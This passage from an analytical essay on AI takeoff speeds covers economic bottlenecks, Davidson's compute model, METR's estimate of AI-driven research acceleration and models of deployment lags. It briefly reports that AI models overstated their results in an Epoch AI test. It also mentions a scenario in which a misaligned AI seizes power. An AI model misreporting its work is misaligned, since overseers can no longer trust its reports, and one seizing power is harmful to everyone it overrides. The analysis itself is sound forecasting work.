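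Their forecast of slow economic effects doesn't depend on learning from use. They expect those effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would therefore leave their account of slow diffusion largely intact. It would, however, count against the three-step argument, at least for some tasks, and against their view that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

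### Cowen's human bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen also expects a slow takeoff, although he is explicitly optimistic about what AI models will be able to do. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that as AI becomes more productive, the people and institutions around it limit the results more. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast the FDA approved them.

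Cowen strengthens the point with the O-ring model, in which the weakest part of a process largely determines its result. In the usual version, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose four steps each go right 90 percent of the time, so the process succeeds 66 percent of the time. If AI takes over three of them and gets each right 99 percent of the time, success rises to 87 percent. Making the AI perfect adds less than three more points, because a person still does the fourth step. He concludes that much of better models' extra intelligence will be wasted wherever they have to work with people.

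The makeup of the economy also matters, because sectors whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a larger share of spending over time, which economists call cost disease. Slow-moving government and government-subsidised sectors already make up much of the economy, and Cowen expects AI to increase their share by speeding up the rest. He also points out that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year through centuries of technological change.

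He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He says compounding would make the world very different within a few decades, but the effect on total output would be fairly modest. Raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent makes an economy only about 16 percent larger after 30 years.

All of this concerns impact takeoff. Cowen gives good reasons why a much better model might not produce many more drugs, but they don't show that developers will struggle to build one. His argument would apply to AI progress itself only if people remained the bottleneck inside AI laboratories.

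### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model leads to a much faster capability takeoff because it lets AI improve the inputs to its own development. As he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, an AI system's abilities depend on the effective compute that goes into training it:

effective compute = amount of computing × quality of algorithms

With more effective compute, AI can do more tasks. It then generates more revenue, which attracts investment, and helps researchers design cheaper chips and better algorithms. The investment, chips and algorithms all raise effective compute again.

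The length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks instead of 20 percent of them, which Davidson calls the difficulty gap, and on how fast effective compute grows:

years of takeoff = log(difficulty gap) / log(growth factor per year)

His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three versions, converted here from powers of ten.

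| Case | Difficulty gap | Growth in effective compute per year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | About 6 months |
| Median | About 3,000 times | About 20 times | About 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million times | About 3 times | About 16 years |

The difficulty gap is the more uncertain of the two inputs. Davidson's argument for a small gap is that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees probably couldn't do even 20 percent of human tasks. Tripling the size of an AI model, with data to match, takes about ten times as much training compute. His argument for a large gap is that AI has unusual strengths, such as memory and tirelessness, which might let it do many tasks long before it can do the rest. Machines have probably taken over most of the work people did in 1700, which was largely farming, using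 methods that leave us far from automating everything.

The growth rate comes from recent trends, adjusted for AI's own help.

| Source of growth in effective compute | Decade before 2023, per year | During takeoff, per year |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on computing | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| Cheaper computing | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Better algorithms | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| All three together | About 10 times | About 20 times |

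Davidson expected growth in spending to slow as companies reached the limits of their budgets and of the world's supply of chips. He expected faster research, which depends on AI doing part of the work, to more than make up for this. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it would have automated 20 to 40 percent of the tasks in AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. These guesses are slightly higher than the 1.25 to 1.67 times that would result if the automated tasks took no time and the rest took as long as before.

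In 2023 he gave a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years and an 80 percent chance that it would last less than ten, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

Davidson guessed, separately from the model, that it would take about ten years to go from actually using AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 percent, provided that AI does what its developers intend. He expected the usual delays, along with resistance from workers and organisations that AI would replace, and caution about handing over important decisions. He wasn't confident, partly because very capable AI might help overcome these barriers, for example by honestly persuading regulators to let it treat diseases.

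The model can't show whether slow adoption slows progress, because it assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it. But Davidson's simulations give a rough sense of how large the effect could be. In them, AI's help with research and development shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, so a three-year takeoff would last about seven and a half years if nobody used AI for that work. A delay in adopting AI for research should lengthen takeoff by less than that.

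He expected such a delay to be short, because AI research is less regulated and companies have every reason to use their best models for it. His forecasts of a three-year capability takeoff and a ten-year deployment are compatible only if AI developers don't have to wait for other users to adopt the technology.

Some of Davidson's inputs now look dated. His median assumption was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ calculations with 2020 algorithms. If it took about 10³¹, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at 70 percent rather than 50. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that forecasts of when such AI will arrive have become earlier across several methods. That suggests a lower training requirement and a faster takeoff, though forecasters may also have moved their dates because of rising investment.

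### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In 2023 there was little evidence on whether slow adoption slows AI progress. The most detailed study since is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

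METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
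| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

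Released products also don't show all of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He argues that looking only at public models could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

These results count against the idea that AI progress must wait for the wider economy to adopt AI. Over roughly the same year, AI spread only gradually among American firms and most of them used it lightly, yet Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. But METR measured progress mostly on well-specified tasks with clear answers, where developers least need to learn from customers. AI could be improving twice as fast as before at programming but much more slowly at managing a difficult client.

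On METR's figures, if AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is the top of the range Davidson guessed in 2023 for when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks. Nobody has measured what share AI could readily automate today, but actual use is far below 20 percent. Either AI can already do much more than firms use it for, or AI research is easier to automate than Davidson expected. Both would let capability get further ahead of deployment.

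### Ten times faster researchers, twice the progress

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Like Davidson, Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through both more computing and better algorithms.

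Suppose computing and algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year. If computing keeps growing as before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important:

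speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

With a fixed amount of computing, doubling the speed of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the labour speed-up to about ten. She stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

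Code output provides weaker support. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR staff member giving his own opinion, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

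If Cotra is roughly right, the tenfold gain in labour speeds up model progress by much less than tenfold, because computing is scarce and ideas are getting harder to find. This is like Cowen's bottleneck, except that the limit is computing rather than people, so a company can relieve it by buying more computers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing for experiments, which is separate from the computing it uses to train its final models. A company has a strong incentive to do this when its researchers suddenly work faster. Tadepalli uses a formula much like Cotra's, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. If computing stays fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but if computing also doubles, twice the labour is enough. After counting the extra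 computing, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent, compared with METR's 80 percent.

The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused both the speedup and the purchase. But even a laboratory that immediately uses its own models still needs money from customers or investors to buy computers.

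Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an early warning threshold for automated research.

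### Evidence against a general speed-up

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI was automating parts of the process with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The model scored above the previous trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and investment.

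The following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true, because if research gets harder each year, AI may be doing essential work that only keeps progress at its old pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. But the safety report is better evidence because it describes an assessment, while the interview includes no measurement.

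The contrast with Anthropic could come from differences in how the two companies work or in how they were measured. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, which suggests a doubling is not yet typical of the industry.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could come up with an important research idea themselves by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

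This test is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. A researcher with a good idea may spend most of her time writing code, running experiments and looking for errors, and AI can do much of that work without coming up with the idea. But if people still have to supply the best ideas, the O-ring argument applies to AI research too, and the speed-up should level off as AI takes over the remaining routine work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

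AI research seems to need little adoption by ordinary firms in the short run, because at least one leading company has probably accelerated its research while most of the economy used AI lightly. How long this can continue depends on what developers still need from outside their own companies.

### Money, data and physical work

Revenue is the most direct link between adoption and progress, because it pays for computing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he covers, it was growing 8-fold a year.

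Spending on AI is so concentrated that a few enthusiastic customers can support a lot of research while most firms hesitate and contribute little. If investors expect adoption to follow, they can also pay for computing years before customers do.

Revenue can't keep growing at this rate without deep use. An industry with revenue of $100 billion that grew eightfold twice would earn $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of annual US GDP. Customers would pay that much only if AI did a large share of their work.

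Slower revenue growth would reduce AI progress less than proportionately. In Tadepalli's formula, halving the computing available for experiments cuts the speed of algorithmic progress by about 27 percent. A developer would also have less computing for training its models, which would slow progress further. Slow adoption therefore slows AI progress by limiting revenue, and this effect becomes stronger as developers' spending outgrows the revenue from their existing customers.

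Data matters more for some tasks than others. Davidson lists features that make a task easier for AI, such as plentiful examples, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and no need to transfer skills from a simulation to the real world. These are also the tasks at which developers can improve AI without outside users. His model ignores data, so it may underestimate how long AI would take to go from performing most tasks to performing all of them. Developers can build simulated offices for practice or hire experts to demonstrate tasks, but neither would show how a real firm's customers react over several years.

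Physical work is the hardest for software to speed up. A laboratory can adopt better algorithms in a day, but a new chip factory takes years to build. New chip designers also need years of training before they can contribute to the most advanced work. AI could do some of their work sooner, but people would still have to install the machines and build power stations and data centres.

In the growth model from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive work would raise total economic output only about fourfold if the amount of physical equipment and the level of technology stayed the same. AI would have to improve technology or add equipment to get past that limit. The exact figure depends on Davidson's assumptions about how easily cognitive work can replace equipment, but building houses would still require materials and machines, however many AI workers there were.

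### Measuring takeoff by physical technology

Cotra proposes a measure of takeoff speed that shows how much physical limits matter. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress these fields would then make in each calendar year, where a year of progress is what humans averaged annually over the past 20 years.

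Suppose batteries normally get 10 percent cheaper every year. A year in which they got 19 percent cheaper would then be two years' worth of progress, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a year in which they got 65 percent cheaper would be about ten. Other fields have no single number like price, so combining progress across fields into one measure would take a lot of judgement.

The yardstick separates views that sound alike when people discuss only the arrival date of human-level AI. On a fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly more capable within months, mostly using existing computers. Physical technology hardly changes at first, then makes centuries of progress in months or even days. On a slow view, AI improves itself rapidly only after it has also automated the physical work behind it, including chipmaking. Takeoff then lasts years, and people outside the AI companies see some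 of it coming. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would speed up progress only modestly or merely prevent it from slowing down.

Cotra's measure falls between capability takeoff and impact takeoff. A benchmark score can rise without anyone building anything, and economic output can stay flat because hospitals and schools are slow to change. Under Cotra's measure, a better battery counts as soon as engineers can make it, even if few people have bought one. The measure therefore detects physical bottlenecks well, but it would miss most of the delays Cowen describes.

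Whose adoption matters for AI progress also depends on which view is right. If the fast view is right, developers need to adopt AI only in their own research, and METR's evidence suggests that at least one has done so. If the slow view is right, chip factories, equipment makers and power companies have to adopt it too. The experience of American manufacturers suggests that AI could lower productivity at these companies before raising it. But a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and have strong reasons to move quickly, so AI could still spread through these industries long before it is common in construction or retail.

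## How to represent lags in a takeoff model

In Davidson's 2023 model, the economy uses each AI system as soon as it can do the work. Adding a lag makes such a model more realistic, but the effect on takeoff depends on the kind of lag. A lag that is the same for everyone delays AI's impact without changing the speed of impact takeoff. Lags that differ between sectors lengthen impact takeoff, and a lag that shrinks as AI improves shortens it. The examples here all start from Davidson's median capability takeoff of three years.

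### A fixed lag

The simplest model applies one lag to everything:

impact(t) = capability(t − L)

A constant lag can be modeled as impact(t) = capability(t − L), where capability(t) is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do in year t, impact(t) is the share it actually does, and L is the lag in years. Suppose AI could do 20 percent of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 3. With a lag of eight years, it does 20 percent in year 8 and all of them in year 11. People get eight more years to prepare, but the rise from 20 to 100 percent still takes three years.

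A fixed lag also doesn't affect other measures of takeoff speed. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Delaying the whole growth curve by eight years can't change whether takeoff counts as slow under this test.

Davidson's definition of capability already allows up to a year for adjustment. A modeller who took the capability curve from Davidson and the lag L from the history of computers would therefore count some of that adjustment twice.

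### Lags that differ between sectors

A programmer can start using a new model the same day, while a hospital may wait years for approval. A model with several sectors gives each its own lag and adds up the results:

deployed(t) = w₁ × C(t − L₁) + w₂ × C(t − L₂) + w₃ × C(t − L₃)

C is the share of capability takeoff completed, which rises evenly from 0 to 100 percent over three years. Each w is a sector's share of the economy's cognitive work, and each L is that sector's lag. Deployed capability is therefore an average of past capability, weighted by each sector's share of that work. The shares and lags in this example are invented.

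| Sector | Share of work | Lag | Effects begin | Effects complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30% | 1 year | Year 1 | Year 4 |
| Offices | 50% | 4 years | Year 4 | Year 7 |
| Medicine and other regulated work | 20% | 10 years | Year 10 | Year 13 |

Each sector goes through its own three-year takeoff, but the economy as a whole takes twelve years. In general, the length is

impact duration = T + longest lag − shortest lag

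where T is the length of capability takeoff. Cutting T from three years to one shortens the impact only from twelve years to ten. When lags vary this much, the speed of capability takeoff has little influence on how long the economy takes to change.

Firms in the same sector also adopt at different times. Even if AI able to do everything appeared tomorrow, adoption would take almost nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of firms if it followed a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.5 a year, roughly the rate in the recent Census Bureau data. Davidson's guesses of three years for capability and about ten for deployment fit this model if the slowest uses lag about seven years behind the fastest.

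A weighted average can still understate the delay. Cowen expects slow sectors to take up a growing share of the economy, so their weight would rise during takeoff. An average also treats sectors as independent. A drug company that uses AI to design molecules in a day still has to wait for hospitals to test them.

### A lag that shrinks

Suppose instead that better AI spreads faster. A capability that appears in year t has its effects in year t + L(t), where L(t) is the lag for AI of that generation. The first effects arrive after the starting lag, L_start. The last arrive T years plus the final lag, L_end, after takeoff begins. Subtracting one date from the other gives

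impact duration = T + L_end − L_start

If capability takeoff lasts three years and the lag falls from 4 years to 1.5, the effects begin in year 4 and finish in year 4.5. Impact takeoff then lasts half a year, a sixth as long as capability takeoff, even though every effect arrives later than it would without a lag.

| Lag at the start | Lag at the end | Impact takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 years | 3 years |
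| 4 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 1.5 years | 6 months |
| 4 years | 1 year | Everything arrives at once |

If the lag falls further, to six months, the formula gives minus half a year. The most capable AI would reach users in year 3.5, before the first generation, which would have reached them in year 4. Since the later AI can also do everything the earlier one could, firms would abandon their unfinished projects, and the effects of both generations would arrive in year 3.5.

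A shrinking lag can also reverse the result of Christiano's test. Suppose that without any lag, world output would double between years 0 and 4 and again between years 4 and 5, which he would call a slow takeoff. If the lag falls from four years at year 0 to one year by year 4 and stays there, the first doubling happens between years 4 and 5 and the second between years 5 and 6. The same capabilities now produce a fast takeoff, because no four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling.

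### The sonic boom argument

Some people expect a fast takeoff for this reason, and their argument is known as the "sonic boom". When an aircraft flies straight towards a listener at the speed of sound, the noise it makes along the way arrives all at once, because later noise has less distance to travel. Similarly, in the lag model, breakthroughs from different years reach broad deployment at the same time if the lag falls by one year every year.

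The argument has four premises:

1. Early AI can do only part of most jobs, so firms have to reorganise before they gain much from it.
2. Reorganising takes years.
3. More capable AI can take over whole jobs, which requires much less reorganising.
4. The more capable AI arrives before firms have finished reorganising for the earlier kind.

If all four hold, firms skip the intermediate models, and the effects of several generations of AI arrive together. A shorter capability takeoff makes this easier, because the lag only has to fall by the length of the takeoff. If T is three years, a four-year lag would have to fall to one year for everything to arrive at once, but if T is six months, it would only have to fall to three and a half years.

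Davidson supports the first two premises in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He argues that automating 20 percent of a job is hard because its tasks depend on one another and the firm has organised the work for one person who knows the full context. Firms can reorganise around partial automation, but this typically takes decades. He concludes that if firms have no time to reorganise, AI has to be quite good before it can readily do even 20 percent of tasks, which leaves it less far to go to do all of them. He still expects partial automation to come first, though perhaps only slightly before full automation.

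AI companies could add to the compression. A company that expects its models to speed up its own research may use its staff and computers for that instead of selling AI to hospitals and banks. Once further research brings smaller gains, the company would try to deploy a far more capable system everywhere at once. In Davidson's most extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic impact from AI until a misaligned system takes power by force, and the lag then drops to nothing without any firm deciding to adopt AI.

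The third premise is the weakest, because a better model can't remove the non-technical limits that Narayanan and Kapoor stress. In the 36-month integration project discussed earlier, AI cut the lag to one year if most of the work was technical, but only to 2.2 years if most of it was people agreeing on new roles and learning them. With a three-year capability takeoff, impact takeoff would last one year in the first case and 2.2 years in the second. The second is faster than capability takeoff but too slow to call a boom.

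Firms may not need to skip models either. Much of the work of adopting an early model, such as cleaning up records, is equally useful for the next one, and a firm that rents AI over the internet can often switch models with little effort. The later model then seems to spread quickly partly because firms had already done the work for the earlier one. But the earlier model would also have had effects, so the economy would have changed more gradually than the sonic boom argument predicts.

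Differences between sectors weaken the argument further. The next table keeps the three sectors from before and lets each lag shrink.

| Sector | Lag at the start | Lag at the end | Effects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 year | 6 months | Years 1 to 3.5 | 2.5 years |
| Offices | 4 years | 1.5 years | Years 4 to 4.5 | 6 months |
| Medicine and other regulated work | 10 years | 8 years | Years 10 to 11 | 1 year |

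Office workers would see a boom, and doctors would see one six years later, but the economy as a whole would still take ten years to change. This combined model seems the most realistic of the four. In it, an economy-wide boom is unlikely unless AI also shortens the longest lags, which mostly come from trials, approval and physical construction. The model is much less reassuring for people in a single occupation, who could see little change for years and then a great deal within months.

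### The same delay, a larger gap

A lag of two years means more when AI is improving quickly. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, the frontier is ahead of a model from L months ago by a factor of

gap = 2^(L/d)

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from METR, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then tested AI models on the same tasks. A model's horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR at first estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, calculated that they were by then growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Growth has not slowed so far. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities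 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

| Lag | Gap if horizons double every 7 months | Gap if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 100-fold |
| 36 months | 35-fold | 1,000-fold |

If a firm always takes two years to put a model to work, it falls further behind the frontier as AI progress speeds up. A constant lag in years can therefore look like a growing failure to adopt. The firm may have switched to the newest model in the meantime, but if it designed its procedures around what a model could do two years ago, it still uses only those capabilities.

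The 100-fold figure assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months throughout the two years. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the horizons of the best public models rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a 47-fold increase over those 20 months, but the actual increase was up to 27-fold. The comparison is rough because METR replaced some of its tasks in between, but a firm using a two-year-old model today is probably somewhat less than 100-fold behind.

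Adoption can also fall behind without any fixed lag. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, note that few researchers have built quantitative models of how AI spreads. In their own model, each technology grows along a logistic curve towards a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop:

growth of use = r × use × (1 − use / ceiling)

The rate r is how fast use grows when it is far below the ceiling. If the ceiling itself grows at a steady rate g that is lower than r, use settles at a constant fraction of it, 1 − g/r. With r at 0.5 a year and g at 0.2, use settles at 60 percent of the ceiling. If g rises to 0.4 and r stays the same, that share drops to 20 percent. If g is above 0.5, use falls further behind the ceiling every year. Low use of AI's potential therefore doesn't show that firms have become slower to adopt it, since faster progress would have the same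 effect.

### What a 100-fold gap in time horizon means

A model with a time horizon 100 times as long is not 100 times as capable in any general sense. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which every step is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives an example from a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

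This matters only a little for today's gap. A hundredth of 27 hours is about 16 minutes, so almost all of the gap lies above the easy range. Gaps measured in 2024 or 2025, when horizons were shorter, may have included more of the easy range.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error largely cancels out when two models are compared. Small errors in the doubling time, however, compound over two years. If the true doubling time is 10 percent longer than 3.6 months, the gap is about 67-fold, and if it is 10 percent shorter, the gap is about 170-fold.

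A more serious limitation is that progress varies with the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train on them. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and the results on those were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful.

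Real work also seems harder than test tasks of the same length. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

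If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference is about 18 months of progress and a 41-fold difference about 19. One could treat work inside these companies as running a year and a half behind the benchmarks. This is a lag in capability, since the companies have no shortage of expertise or willingness to use their own models. Limited capability may also explain part of what looks like slow adoption elsewhere. But Naam also reports that the difference is growing, so a fixed 18-month lag would probably be too optimistic. His benchmark figures are also extrapolations.

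In a takeoff model, the time horizon is a reasonable measure of how fast AI is improving at software tasks with checkable answers. A modeller who applied the same growth rate to management or nursing would overstate how much AI capability firms in those fields are leaving unused.

### How GATE handles delays

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI automation could affect the world economy. One part turns investment into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can automate, and a third turns automation into economic output. Some of that output funds more investment, and the cycle repeats. An organisational lag such as L would go between the second and third parts.

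GATE produces some delays through costs instead of waiting times. A buyer who wants two AI chips instead of one pays about $30,000 for each, but when the whole world tries to build much more computing capacity at once, suppliers run short and each extra unit costs more than the last. If $100 billion worth of data centres would cost $200 billion to build in one year but $150 billion over two, many companies would take the two years. GATE applies the same idea to other equipment, so the economy takes time to adjust even without a lag set in advance.

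Running costs create another delay. In GATE, a model can handle harder tasks if it uses more compute for each one. In the documentation's example, a model with 100 times the usual running compute matches one trained with ten times as much effective compute. If training compute grows tenfold a year, the second model arrives a year later and does the same tasks without the extra running compute. At twentyfold growth, which Davidson expects during takeoff, the wait falls to about nine months. The time between AI first doing a task at high cost and doing it affordably would therefore shrink as progress sped up, which the sonic boom argument depends on.

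GATE lets users assume either that people who lose their work to AI move smoothly to other tasks or that they never work again. It does not estimate the true delay, which lies somewhere between these extremes, but users can check whether a conclusion holds under both assumptions.

An optional addition to the model makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation will take. They revise their beliefs as they see results, and Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. If firms take years to use what AI can already do, investors who judge AI by its economic results will learn late how capable it is and may invest less in the meantime, which could slow AI progress itself.

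### How the AI Futures Model handles delays

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its model to predict when AI will reach certain levels of capability. The first is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The last is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every task.

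The first two milestones concern AI companies, which face the shortest lags. The third covers all white-collar work, but it too refers to what AI could do. After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will reach the third milestone before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. Forecasting when AI will actually do the work of, say, lawyers and accountants requires adding a lag.

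The choice of data can still bring adoption into the model. The original version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of these horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, which contributed to earlier forecasts. But people disagree about which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies).

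Uplift measures AI in use, so it already includes any delay in adoption inside the companies where it is measured. Revenue also depends on how quickly customers elsewhere adopt AI. If firms finish integrating last year's models, revenue could jump without any improvement in AI, and a takeoff model that uses revenue as a proxy for capability would then predict earlier dates. Slow adoption could make its predictions too late. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift, which seems the right choice for handling lags.

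### Which parameters can history supply?

Historical evidence helps with some parts of a lag model but is nearly useless for the part most important to the sonic boom argument.

| Parameter | Evidence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Lag at the start of takeoff | Computers took 8 to 15 years to raise productivity; coding assistants spread within 1 to 4 years | Fair, if the modeller states what kind of use counts |
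| Differences between sectors | Surveys of firms; hybrid corn, which reached some districts much later than others | Good for the order of sectors, weaker for the exact lags |
| Weight of each sector | Current wages and output | Good at first, worse as the economy changes |
| Lag at the end of takeoff | No earlier technology could help to install itself | Poor |
| Length of capability takeoff | Trends in computing, algorithms and AI research | Adoption history has almost nothing to contribute |

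Past trends suggest that lags would shrink very little during a takeoff. In Fink and colleagues' data, the time an invention takes to reach a country has halved roughly every 60 years. At that rate, a four-year lag would fall to about 3.9 years during a three-year takeoff. Even the fastest trend they found, a halving every 12 years for mobile networks, would reduce the lag only to 3.4 years, and impact takeoff would last about 2.4 years. The half-year boom would require the lag to halve about every two years.

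But those trends describe how lags change from one invention to the next, while the sonic boom argument is about a single technology that improves as it spreads and may do part of the installation itself. A modeller who has no other evidence can sensibly use the historical trend as a default, and anyone who assumes that lags will fall much faster should explain which part of the delay AI will remove.

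Expert surveys are not a good substitute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and attributes the difference partly to deployment. But this 69-year gap doesn't measure the deployment lag, because respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible and to ignore adoption. The gap is also unstable. It was 104 years in the previous survey, a year earlier.

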